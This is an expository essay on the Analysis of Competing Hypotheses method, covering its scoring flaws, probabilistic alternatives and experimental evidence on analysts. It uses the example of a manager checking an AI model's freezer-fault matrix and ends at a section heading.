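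Evidence that strongly favours A over B will often count against B, so it still enters the score through B's column. The rule loses evidence that A predicts well and B predicts only moderately, such as items 1 to 4 above. Step 4 can make this loss worse. A 2009 US government handbook suggests that evidence which could support more than one hypothesis is unimportant for choosing between them. An analyst following that advice would delete item 3, although it is somewhat likelier under A.

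"Consistent" also has no agreed meaning. Mandel and colleagues point out that it could mean how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two go together. The choice of meaning can change the result. Suppose the manager corrects the freezer matrix so that the last row reads "door open from 21:55 until morning". A freezer can have both a leak and an open door, so someone who takes "consistent" to mean "could both be true" will write "fits" under the leak. The leak and the open door then tie at zero conflicts, even though the log shows that the door was open all night.

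Now suppose the manager asks how likely that log entry would be if a leak were the cause. If the staff leave the door open about one night in a hundred, the probability is about 1%, compared with nearly 100% if the open door were the cause. She would write "conflicts" under the leak, and the matrix would favor the open door. When an AI model has filled in the cells, she can't tell from the word "fits" which question the model answered.

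The score also leaves out base rates. With the first set of likelihoods, A's probability is 71% only if A and B are equally common to begin with. If A accounts for one case in five, its probability drops to 38%, and B is more likely than A whenever A's base rate is below about 29%. Heuer allows general knowledge as evidence, so an analyst could add a row for A's rarity. But that row would lower A's score by at most two points, whether A accounts for one case in five or one in five thousand.

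A matrix can also mislead by counting the same evidence more than once. In the freezer matrix, both the power meter and the motor log count against a power failure. If the motor log gets its readings from the power meter, a single fault could make both wrong, yet the total still shows two conflicts. Using Bayes' theorem doesn't prevent this if the analyst multiplies the rows without checking whether they share a source. In the example with A and B, suppose that items 1, 2 and 4 are three reports of one conversation. Counting them as one item reduces A's probability from 71% to 44%, which puts B ahead.

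Tim van Gelder, a philosopher who works on argument maps, has objected to the matrix itself as well as to its scoring. He argues that whether evidence is consistent with a hypothesis depends on other assumptions. A log entry recording a door as closed counts against the hypothesis that it was open only if the sensor works and the clock is right, and the matrix has nowhere to put an argument about the sensor. He also complains that analysts have to make many separate judgements, most of which do little to identify the best hypothesis, and that they get lost in matrices of a realistic size.

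### The case for the matrix

Heuer called the count of minuses a rough ranking, not a calculation of probability, because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a single symbol cannot express degrees of inconsistency. He told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." On this view, the score mainly helps an analyst find the few items that deserve more thought. In the example above, the preference for B rests entirely on item 5, so an analyst could ask whether that item is damaging enough to outweigh the rest.

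He also had a practical reason for concentrating on contrary evidence. Almost anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a favourite theory, because most of them would fit any reasonable theory. Evidence that clearly conflicts with a plausible hypothesis is harder to find and more useful. People also tend to give too much weight to support for what they already believe, so a rule that emphasises contrary evidence might correct for this habit, even if it would be a poor rule for an unbiased reasoner. So far, experiments with analysts have given little support to the claim that using ACH has this effect.

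The matrix is also easy to use. An analyst needs only pen and paper and doesn't have to invent a probability for every cell. Filling in the columns takes time, but Heuer saw that as a benefit because analysts then spend longer on the hypotheses they had thought unlikely. In his experience, they often ended up less sure of their first answer. That is an improvement only if they had been too confident in it, though Heuer thought the doubt might well reflect the true state of the evidence.

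Finally, a completed matrix leaves an audit trail. Two people who disagree about a conclusion can find the cells they rated differently and argue about those. But Heuer described each cell as shorthand for complex reasoning that the analyst has already done. The freezer manager hasn't done that reasoning, so she can see that the model wrote "fits" but not why.

The trail is also weaker evidence of a check than one might expect. If analysts disagree with the matrix, Heuer tells them to add whatever they left out until it reflects their best judgement. That is sensible if they overlooked something, but it also lets them keep adding rows until the matrix matches their original view.

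### Putting probabilities in the cells

The most direct fix is to replace the ratings with likelihoods and apply Bayes' theorem. Computer scientists at the University of South Carolina wrote a program that translates ACH matrices into Bayesian networks, diagrams of events joined by links that carry probabilities. A network can show that two reports come from the same source, so it can avoid double counting. But representing such dependence requires more numbers. Five independent yes-or-no items need five likelihoods for each hypothesis, or 31 if any item might depend on any combination of the others.

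An overseer may not be able to judge those numbers. Murukannaiah, Kalia and colleagues (2015), in *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Argumentation-Based Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, ask how an analyst should choose the network's structure and starting probabilities and record the reasons for those choices. They also doubt that people will always understand probabilities that come purely from statistical data.

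Exact figures can also give a false sense of certainty. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) warns that Bayesian analysis can't fully remove subjective bias. It also warns that simplified models tend to produce extreme likelihoods when they don't account for the possibility of unreliable data or the different forms each hypothesis could take.

In the example with A and B, a modest doubt about one report changes which hypothesis is more probable. In the last row of the table of likelihoods, A had a probability of 20%, because item 5 had one chance in a hundred of appearing if A were true. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the report behind item 5 is worthless, in which case its likelihood is 0.5 under both A and B. Its overall likelihood is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059 under A and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32 under B. Item 5 now favours B by about 5 to 1 instead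 of 30 to 1, and A's probability rises to 58%.

### Leaving room for ignorance

Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, keep Heuer's steps for listing hypotheses and reporting conclusions but replace the scoring. Subjective logic is a way of calculating with opinions that may be partly or wholly uncertain. An opinion divides a total of 1 between belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, and also includes a base rate *a*. The probability it implies is

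*E* = *b* + *a* × *u*

With a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a base rate of 0.5, this gives a probability of 0.8. The advantage over a plain probability is clearest near 50%. Someone with strong evidence that a coin is fair has a belief of 0.5 and a disbelief of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about whether a freezer door was open has an uncertainty of 1. Both opinions imply a probability of 50%, but only the second suggests that finding out more would be worthwhile.

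Pope and Jøsang also address the vagueness of "consistent" by making the analyst answer a definite question in each cell. In an example they borrow from Stech and Elsaesser, inspectors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Uranium enrichment programmes release krypton, but oil companies also use it to test pipelines for leaks. An analyst who considers only the first source may conclude that the country probably has an enrichment programme. The analyst therefore has to ask how likely the gas would be both with and without such a programme.

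Invented figures can show the size of the mistake. Suppose one such country in ten has an enrichment programme, and inspectors would find krypton in 90% of those that do. An analyst who forgets the pipelines might guess that inspectors would find it in only 5% of the others. Finding krypton would then make the probability of a programme 67%. If the true figure for the others is 60%, the probability is 14%.

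That way of asking suits evidence that is a trace or symptom of the hypothesis. When the evidence could be a cause, Pope and Jøsang recommend asking how likely the hypothesis is with and without it. In 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would regard Soviet missiles in Cuba as a grave threat. An analyst who asks how likely the warning would be if missiles were on their way may take the warning as a sign of them. Asking instead how likely missiles are, given the warning, makes it easier to remember that Kennedy meant to deter them.

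For one-off events, Pope and Jøsang recommend giving every hypothesis the same base rate, so four hypotheses would each start at 25%. They want any reason for favouring one hypothesis to be listed as evidence, partly so that nobody counts it twice. But the starting probability of a general cause then depends on how many hypotheses it is split into. If an AI model lists a leak at a valve, a leak at a joint, a leak in a pipe and an open door, leaks start with a combined probability of 75%. This is a formal version of the problem that support theory describes in people.

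Pope and Jøsang's method also needs a computer for its calculations, so it loses some of the simplicity that made ACH attractive. *An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses* takes a related approach. It uses belief functions, which also separate doubt from disbelief, to represent uncertainty about the weight of evidence and to automate part of the procedure.

### Asking for the reasons behind a rating

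Murukannaiah and colleagues add arguments instead of probabilities. In their example, a city can afford to improve security on its trains or at its hotels, but not both. American intelligence suspects an attack on trains, British intelligence suspects an attack on hotels, and the trains recently got a new security system. The British suspicion and the new system both count against spending the money on trains, while only the American suspicion counts against spending it on hotels, so ACH selects the hotels.

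In their version, the analyst fits each item into an argumentation scheme, a common pattern of reasoning with critical questions for testing it. For an argument from expert opinion, the questions include whether the expert is credible and whether the claim rests on evidence. In the example, the analyst learns that the Americans have helped to foil several attacks and have shared the messages behind their warning. The analyst also learns that attackers struck the Delhi metro even though it had the same security system. After scoring each argument for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, the analyst recommends protecting the trains.

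The reversal comes from the new facts and the analyst's judgement of them. Someone using ordinary ACH could have looked for the same facts, but the schemes prompt the analyst to look. In a test with 20 students, those using the schemes searched for more keywords, stated more of their assumptions and agreed more with one another than those using ACH, but they took longer. The scenario had no known correct answer, so the test could not show whether the students using the schemes were right more often.

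AI systems can now take over much of this work. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model extracts claims and evidence from documents and records whether each item supports or attacks the claims under comparison. It also has a place for the warrant, the often unstated rule that makes a piece of evidence relevant to a claim. In the freezer example, one warrant is that the door sensor accurately records whether the door is open. A reader can then accept the log entry but question the sensor, which an ACH cell does not allow.

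The user can override the model's ratings, and the model's suggested changes to an argument take effect only if the user accepts them. Vink and colleagues tried the system with four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology. They distinguished between the role evidence plays in an argument and how much they would trust it, which depended on factors such as how authoritative and recent the source was. The study examined how participants reasoned with the system and did not measure whether it helped them catch the model's mistakes.

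## Do intelligence analysts judge better when they use the matrix?

The US government's 2009 handbook calls ACH highly effective for analysts with a large amount of data to evaluate. Mandel and colleagues point out that the handbook cites no evidence for this. A few researchers had tested the technique by then, but most of their experiments could not show whether people who used the matrix were right more often.

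### The early experiments

Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, tested structured methods on intelligence analysts in a study dated January 2000. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), he concluded that analysts would benefit from a more structured approach. But ACH helped the analysts find the correct answer to only one of two problems, both of which had fewer than 20 pieces of evidence.

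That summary of Folker's results comes from *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), who wanted to try ACH on a harder problem. They studied confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it more weight. Their 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. The participants had to judge what caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. A crewman might have rammed the gunpowder bags in too hard, friction might have produced a spark, or a gun captain might have planted a device.

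Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each round. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the first two rounds favoured the ramming and the planted device, though by their own ratings the evidence as a whole favoured friction. Twelve of the 24 participants filled in a matrix as they read, and the others read without one.

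People gave more weight to evidence that agreed with their current beliefs, but those beliefs did not affect whether they saw an item as supporting or contradicting an explanation. ACH reduced this bias only among people with no experience as analysts. The same team published the experiment in a journal under the same title (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008).

The experiment split 24 people by both method and experience, so each group had only about six members. Participants with and without ACH also rated the evidence at different times, because those without it filled in the matrix only after reading all 60 items. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could measure bias but not whether anyone was right.

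Pirolli, Good and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, compared ACH on a computer with ACH on paper. The 25 students at the US Naval Postgraduate School considered about as many hypotheses and pieces of evidence either way, but found the work less demanding on the computer. No group worked without ACH. In a separate test in the same report, six naval reservists solved one problem in their usual way and a second with the software. They explored more hypotheses with the software and expected it to improve their reports. But they always used the software second, so practice may explain the extra hypotheses. Their expectations are also not evidence that their reports were more accurate.

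Dhami, Belton and Mandel describe two more small studies in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (2019). Convertino and colleagues (2008) had nine groups of three students use a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Again, everyone used ACH, so the study had no comparison without it. Kretz and colleagues compared ACH with two other techniques among 27 junior engineers and found no consistent advantage, but neither of the other techniques was mainly a way of testing hypotheses.

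### Four tribes and one captive

An experiment with 50 working analysts at a UK intelligence organisation came closer to answering the question, because it had a control group and a task with a correct answer. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) analysed the probabilities that the analysts gave at the end, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) analysed the analysts' written work. Both papers describe the same 50 people, so they don't confirm each other independently.

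The analysts were on average 28 years old and had worked in the job for 14 months. The researchers randomly chose half of them to take the organisation's half-day ACH course before the experiment and to use all eight steps on the task. The other half, who took the course afterwards, were told to consider how likely each hypothesis was, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. These instructions cover some of what ACH requires, so the experiment compared ACH with a little sensible guidance rather than with none.

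The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captive belonged to. In the scenario, their government had captured a randomly chosen inhabitant of an imaginary region called Zuma and given him a truth serum. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 attributes were in each tribe. In the Acanda tribe, for example, 10% of people were under 40, 75% used social media and 90% practised a religion. The captive was under 40, used social media and did not practise a religion.

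Bayes' theorem gives the correct probabilities, on the assumption that the attributes are independent of one another within each tribe:

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.8 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The last column shows how far the attributes raise or lower each tribe's chances. The attributes favour Acanda and Conda about equally, so an analyst who ignored the population shares would have had trouble choosing between them. An analyst who looked only at the shares would have picked Dengo. An analyst needs both kinds of information to arrive at Conda, and ACH has no step for considering base rates such as the population shares.

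### What ACH changed

| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Chose Conda as the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Identified all 12 attributes as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
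| Correlation between rated and true usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Chance could account for the differences in the first three rows, but probably not for those in the other four.

The mean absolute error is the average gap between an analyst's probabilities and the correct ones, so an error of 0.26 means the analyst was off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe. Both groups did badly, since someone who wrote 25% for every tribe without reading about the captive would have had an error of only 0.135.

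Much of the error came from the unpacking effect, which made the four probabilities add up to well over 1. When the same analysts judged whether the captive came from one of the two hostile tribes or one of the two friendly ones, their probabilities added up to almost exactly 1.

Heuer meant ACH to give only a rough ranking, but the ACH group didn't rank the tribes noticeably better either. The average correlation between an analyst's ranking and the correct one was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without. Only one analyst in the ACH group put all four tribes in the right order. Ties were part of the problem, and Dhami and colleagues partly blame the rating scale. Converting exact percentages into five grades removes differences that could have separated the tribes.

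ACH clearly helped the analysts with one thing, judging how useful each attribute was. After the task, they rated each attribute's usefulness, and Mandel and colleagues compared these ratings with how much knowing the attribute improves the chance of picking the right tribe. The ACH group's ratings were much more accurate. They seem to have learned which items mattered by rating every item against every hypothesis.

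This knowledge did not make their probabilities more accurate. In the control group, the analysts who were better at recognising useful evidence also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42). In the ACH group, this relationship was almost absent (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues suggest this happened because ACH has analysts work along the rows, one piece of evidence at a time, and then gives them only a crude rule for combining the evidence in each column. They had not predicted the result and call this explanation speculative.

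Knowing which evidence to check could help an overseer more than accurate probabilities would. But the analysts who got better at identifying that evidence had filled in the matrix themselves.

### When the conclusion doesn't match the matrix

All 25 analysts in the ACH group drew a matrix. Only five then ranked the tribes as ACH requires, by counting the evidence against each one. Nineteen counted the evidence for and against each tribe, and one counted only the evidence in favour.

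They may have had good reason to ignore the rule, since it discards information, and they weren't unusual. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which US army intelligence officers resisted using ACH after training and repeated instructions. The UK Ministry of Defence's own handbook also departs from Heuer's rule, because it has analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis and then add up the scores. The experiment therefore tested what analysts do after an ordinary ACH course, not how well Heuer's procedure would work if people followed it exactly.

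Nine of the 25 analysts in the ACH group reached a final conclusion that did not match their revised matrix. All 16 control analysts for whom the researchers could make the same comparison reached a conclusion that matched their working. The ACH group also rated the evidence less consistently. Only one of the 25 applied the same standard to every item, compared with four of the nine control analysts whose ratings the researchers could assess.

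A completed matrix may not show how the analyst reasoned. A supervisor who checked every cell in these 25 analyses against the source material could have approved the whole table in nine cases and still not known why the analyst chose that tribe. In most of the others, the supervisor would have had to guess how the analyst got from the ratings to the answer, because the official rule could give a different ranking.

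A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because an analyst may notice that the totals give an implausible answer and overrule them, as Heuer said analysts should. But the table then leaves out the analyst's reason for doing so, which may be what a supervisor should examine.

An overseer can easily check for this kind of problem by adding up the columns and comparing the result with the stated conclusion, then asking for an explanation if they differ. If the freezer model's matrix favoured an open door but its answer recommended calling a technician about a leak, the manager would know something was wrong before opening any logs. The check won't catch a wrong conclusion that matches the matrix, as happened in the original freezer example.

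### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' answers afterwards. Their first method, coherentisation, replaces a set of probabilities with the closest set that adds up to 100%. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so coherentisation takes five points off each to give 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

This reduced the mean error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15, a fall of 35%. Dividing each probability by the total would have reduced it slightly more, to 0.13. The correction helped the ACH group more, because excessive totals accounted for 73% of its error, compared with 50% in the control group. Afterwards the two groups were almost equally accurate. So if ACH did make the analysts' probabilities less accurate, it did so mainly by inflating them, which simple arithmetic could correct.

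The second method averaged several analysts' corrected probabilities. Averaging across all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of that improvement came from averaging the probabilities of just two or three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more coherent did not help.

These percentages overstate how well the methods work. After the first correction, the typical analyst was still no more accurate than someone who wrote 25% for every tribe. Averaging also reduces error even without expertise, because answers that are too high and too low cancel out and the average moves towards 25%. When the researchers averaged randomly generated answers, the error fell by a similar amount. However, only the real analysts' averages got closer to the correct order of the tribes as the group grew, so the analysts did have some knowledge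 to combine.

An organisation could check AI output the same way by asking two or three overseers to write down their probabilities separately before discussing them. Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% is riskier, because that is only right if the list of hypotheses is complete. Suppose the freezer manager gives a leak 60%, a faulty thermometer 30% and an iced-up coil 30%, but the true cause is the door, which nobody has thought of. Dividing each number by the total gives 50%, 25% and 25%, which looks more sensible but leaves no probability for the door.

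### Tests with less tidy evidence

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) had people judge probabilities before and after using ACH. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports that their judgements became less coherent, and were not significantly more or less accurate than a control group's. The average of people's answers was more accurate before ACH than after it.

The same experiment tested whether people would count evidence twice. Two of the clues were perfectly correlated, so the second added nothing to the first, but ACH users tended to rate them as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. Users seem to have copied the pattern of ratings from one row to the other rather than discounting the second clue.

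Participants in both experiments received exact percentages and could assume they were accurate. Real analysts rarely get evidence like that, so Karvetski and Mandel designed a more realistic test for *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases had a background check and reports from two informants. The background check used words such as "likely", and the informants' reports came with the reliability and credibility ratings that intelligence services use.

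Before seeing the cases, the participants put their own numbers on these labels, which let the researchers calculate what each person should conclude by their own standards. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75% and expects a weak informant to be right 55% of the time and a strong one 95% of the time. In one case, the background check finds that the suspect is likely to be a street artist, the weak informant agrees and the strong informant disagrees. The odds that the suspect is a street artist start at 3 to 1, rise to about 3.7 to 1 after the weak informant's report, and fall to about 1 to 5 after the strong informant's. This person should therefore put the probability that the suspect is a gang member at about 84%.

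ACH did not bring people's judgements closer to these calculated answers. With or without it, they picked the same hypothesis as the calculation about 65% of the time, and they were much too cautious. The probabilities calculated from their own numbers were on average 33 points away from 50%, but the probabilities they gave, after the researchers scaled them to add up to 100%, were on average only 13 points away.

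ACH may have made people slightly less consistent. The six cases formed three pairs. Both cases in a pair had the same evidence, but with the roles of gang member and street artist swapped, so a perfectly consistent person would give mirror-image answers. ACH users missed this by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If an informant is right only half the time, their claim that the suspect is a street artist is not evidence either way, and both cells in that row should get the same rating. Participants tended to rate such claims as favouring whatever the informant had said, about 30% as strongly as a claim they considered certain. Several worthless reports could therefore outweigh a good one. People without ACH may have made the same mistake, but the researchers had no ratings from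 them.

Two other experiments looked at bias. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* reports that Whitesmith (2019) found no reduction with ACH in either confirmation bias or the influence of evidence order. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH and the other only read about cognitive bias. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and became less convinced of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

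### Reading a matrix that someone else filled in

Participants in nearly all of these experiments filled in the cells themselves. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) instead gave 161 university students and staff finished analyses to read, which is closer to what an overseer of AI does. Each analysis had two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence. One group saw the usual ACH matrix, with hypotheses as columns, another saw the same table with hypotheses as rows, and the third read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

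The researchers chose the ratings so that people's answers would reveal how they had reached them. If a strong rating counts for two points and an ordinary one for one, the ACH matrix in the main task gave these totals:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | 9 | 6 |
| Evidence against | 10 | 4 |
| Difference | −1 | +2 |

People who look only at the supporting evidence will choose A, while those who consider the evidence against, alone or with the supporting evidence, will choose B. With the ACH matrix, 62% chose A, similar to the 67% who chose it after reading the paragraphs. When the matrix's rows and columns were swapped, only 39% chose A.

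So the ordinary matrix did not draw people's attention to contrary evidence, though doing so is supposed to be its great strength. The researchers think the other table worked better because people could read everything about one hypothesis along a row before moving on to the next. In an ACH matrix, they have to keep a running impression of both hypotheses as they go down the page.

That conclusion depends on one task, and the two tables may not have had identical contents. In the appendix, two of the ratings for hypothesis B differ between the tables, so B has 7 points for and 5 against in the sideways table. Hypothesis A would still come out ahead for analysts who looked only at the support, but by a smaller margin. Unless this is a printing error, it could explain some of the difference in results between the layouts.

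The researchers also tested whether readers took account of the credibility of the evidence. They added credibility ratings to a matrix so that the better hypothesis changed from A to B. Between 75% and 78% of the people who had previously chosen A switched to B, with no real difference between layouts.

However, these readers could not check the ratings, because their tables contained entries such as "evidence from source 4: highly consistent" but not the evidence itself. The study shows how people combine ratings somebody else supplied. No layout could have helped these readers find an error like the freezer model's misread log.

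In a second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked through similar tasks, all in the ACH layout. Two thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% relied only on contrary evidence. Most therefore did not show the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Almost all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility ratings called for it. Only a third of those who relied solely on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, did so. That group had just nine members, and they had not been assigned their strategy, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

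### Are these tests fair to ACH?

The most obvious complaint is that the tasks are artificial. In the tribe experiment, the analysts received every hypothesis and every relevant fact, with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues accept that real work isn't like this but argue that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one.

That reply is only partly convincing. Heuer wanted ACH to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible explanation, but the tribe task removes that danger by listing the four possibilities. All 25 untrained control analysts identified all four, so ACH could not improve on that step. The exact percentages also put ACH at a disadvantage, since its users converted them into rough grades while other analysts could work with the numbers directly. The graffiti experiment addressed this second problem by using vague evidence, and ACH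 still showed no benefit, but that experiment also supplied the hypotheses. Apart from hints such as the six reservists, research has largely not tested whether ACH leads analysts to think of explanations they would otherwise have missed.

The experiments are also small. With 25 people in each group, a test would detect a real difference as large as the one in mean error only about a third of the time, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 24 percentage points in the share of analysts who chose the right tribe to a rise of about 29. The data on the probabilities are more informative, and suggest that ACH could have reduced the mean error by at most about 2 points and might have increased it by as much as 11. A large improvement in accuracy is therefore unlikely, at least on this kind of task. The graffiti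 experiment had more than four times as many participants and would probably have detected a moderate benefit.

Inexperience is another possible explanation. The UK analysts were mostly new to the job and had only half a day of ACH training, and many of the other participants weren't analysts at all. More practice might have helped them follow the steps better. But in the battleship experiment, only people without experience benefited, so beginners ought to have been the easiest to help. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH may harm the best analysts' judgment the most, by drawing their attention from the problem to the procedure, while perhaps helping the weakest analysts. They leave that idea for future research.

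## What did intelligence agencies learn from evaluating structured techniques?

Agencies had committed to ACH long before most of the experiments on it took place. ACH is one of dozens of structured analytic techniques, the step-by-step procedures that intelligence services teach to make analysis explicit and less biased. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down the assumptions behind their conclusion and question each one. In other techniques, they describe several possible futures or list indicators, which are observable signs of where events are heading.

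### How the techniques became official

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman) traces the reforms to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Several inquiries put most of the blame on the intelligence agencies. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required the agencies to use "alternative analysis", then a common name for structured techniques.

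In 2007, the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a set of standards called Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives where appropriate and argue logically. Afterward, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began teaching four techniques to every new analyst, and the Marine Corps developed a set of 28 for use on the battlefield.

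Testing did not keep up with the use of the techniques. Heuer said in 2009 that no part of US intelligence had the authority or the money to test them systematically. He and his co-author Randolph Pherson defended them on the ground of "face validity", meaning that it is reasonable to use a technique if it targets a known weakness in human thinking and seems to work. In *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said the techniques were meant to reduce bias, improve teamwork and document the reasoning behind judgements, but regretted how little anyone had done to find out whether they achieve these aims.

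### Comparing finished reports

In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) of RAND, a policy research institute, looked for the effects of the techniques in real intelligence reports. They interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found that no agency routinely measured how often its analysts used the techniques or what difference this made. They then read 63 reports, including some from the National Intelligence Council, which draws on all the agencies.

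| Reports | Number read | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers from July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and DIA papers from 2013 on four selected issues | 20 | 8 |

Two of the four National Intelligence Council papers used a technique only in a box or an appendix. Analysts may also have used techniques without mentioning them. The researchers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because nearly all included a note on the analysts' methods.

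The researchers judged the reports against the standards in Directive 203. Reports that used a structured technique covered a broader range of outcomes and implications, while the others tended to predict a single outcome and assume that current trends would continue. The reports with techniques were also slightly better at logical argument and at separating assumptions from judgements. The two groups did about equally well on the remaining standards, and some reports without a technique were excellent.

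The main finding is nearly true by definition. Of the 18 reports that used a technique, ten used alternative scenarios, and a report with four scenarios will cover more outcomes than one with a single forecast. None of the 18 presented a competing-hypotheses matrix, so the review provides no evidence for or against ACH. The reports also dealt mainly with how events might develop, whereas someone checking an AI's diagnosis of a freezer wants to know what has already happened.

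Broader coverage also does not imply better judgement. Artner and colleagues did not assess whether any of the reports proved accurate, but they mention two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Support theory would predict this, because spelling out a possibility tends to make it seem more likely. Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence services use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will occur.

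### What the reader could not see

The RAND researchers agreed to some extent with advocates' frequent claim that structured techniques make reasoning transparent, but most of the scenario papers in the 2013 sample didn't explain where the scenarios came from. Readers could not tell whether the analysts had followed a structured method or relied on intuition, or which experts they had consulted. One CIA assessment said that two factors would be decisive without explaining why the analysts had chosen those two. Another set out the cases of two opposing teams without making clear whether the analysts really disagreed or had taken sides for the exercise.

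One paper described scenarios from the viewpoint of a foreign government. Some of the wording implied that the United States had intelligence about that government's thinking, but the analysts might equally have imagined what the government would think. How much a reader should trust the scenarios depends heavily on which is true. A reader can have the same doubt about an AI's set of hypotheses, because "the door may have been open" could come from a log entry or from the model's general knowledge of freezers.

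The researchers recommended that analysts explain their method in a box or appendix and name indicators specific enough for someone to observe. They doubted that senior officials would have the time or inclination to retrace the reasoning behind several opposing outcomes, and thought papers built entirely around a technique might better suit other analysts and working-level officials.

### Why finished reports cannot show cause

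Analysts choose when to use a technique, and their reasons may also affect the quality of the report. According to the RAND interviews, some offices used the techniques most on hard questions for senior readers. These questions probably get more time, better analysts and closer editing. Reports on broad strategic questions also tend to cover several outcomes, whatever method the analyst uses. The reports that used techniques might therefore have been broader even without them.

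The bias could also make a technique look less effective than it is. If analysts turn to the technique when the evidence is thin, their reports could look worse than reports on easy questions even though it helped.

Larger samples would not remove this problem. Artner and colleagues proposed interviewing authors, checking old reports against facts that emerged later, and running experiments that compare analysts who use a technique with similar analysts who do not. Only the experiments would separate the effect of a technique from the reasons for choosing it. The researchers presented their review as a trial of the approach rather than a verdict. Artner later said the intelligence community had not funded a continuation.

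### Analysts who never use them

For his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency and interviewed 15 of them afterwards. About one in three said they never used the techniques, although the law had required their use for years.

Analysts who had received training were more likely to use the techniques, with a moderate association of 0.41 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1. Those who thought the techniques valuable also used them more, but that link was weaker, at 0.23, and may partly reflect people coming to value what they already use. Coulthart found no significant relationship between use and time pressure, although nearly everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts consider the techniques too time-consuming. A survey of 80 people could easily miss a small effect. Still, if time isn't the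 main obstacle, software that fills in a table within seconds may not persuade sceptical analysts to rely on the table.

Coulthart also reviewed research on 12 core techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming, and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the favoured view. He reached his favourable verdict on ACH before most of the experiments comparing its users with a control group on tasks with a correct answer, and those experiments have not supported it.

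His more detailed findings fit the later evidence better. Weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which counts against the scoring rule in ACH. He also found that face-to-face collaboration reduced creativity. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported both conclusions, but a test that small can't add much confidence.

He also found that conflict tended to improve analysis, though it may matter whether the conflict is genuine. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes left them more confident in their original view. A colleague who really thinks the freezer door was open may be harder to dismiss than one assigned to say so.

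### Two ways structure could make analysis worse

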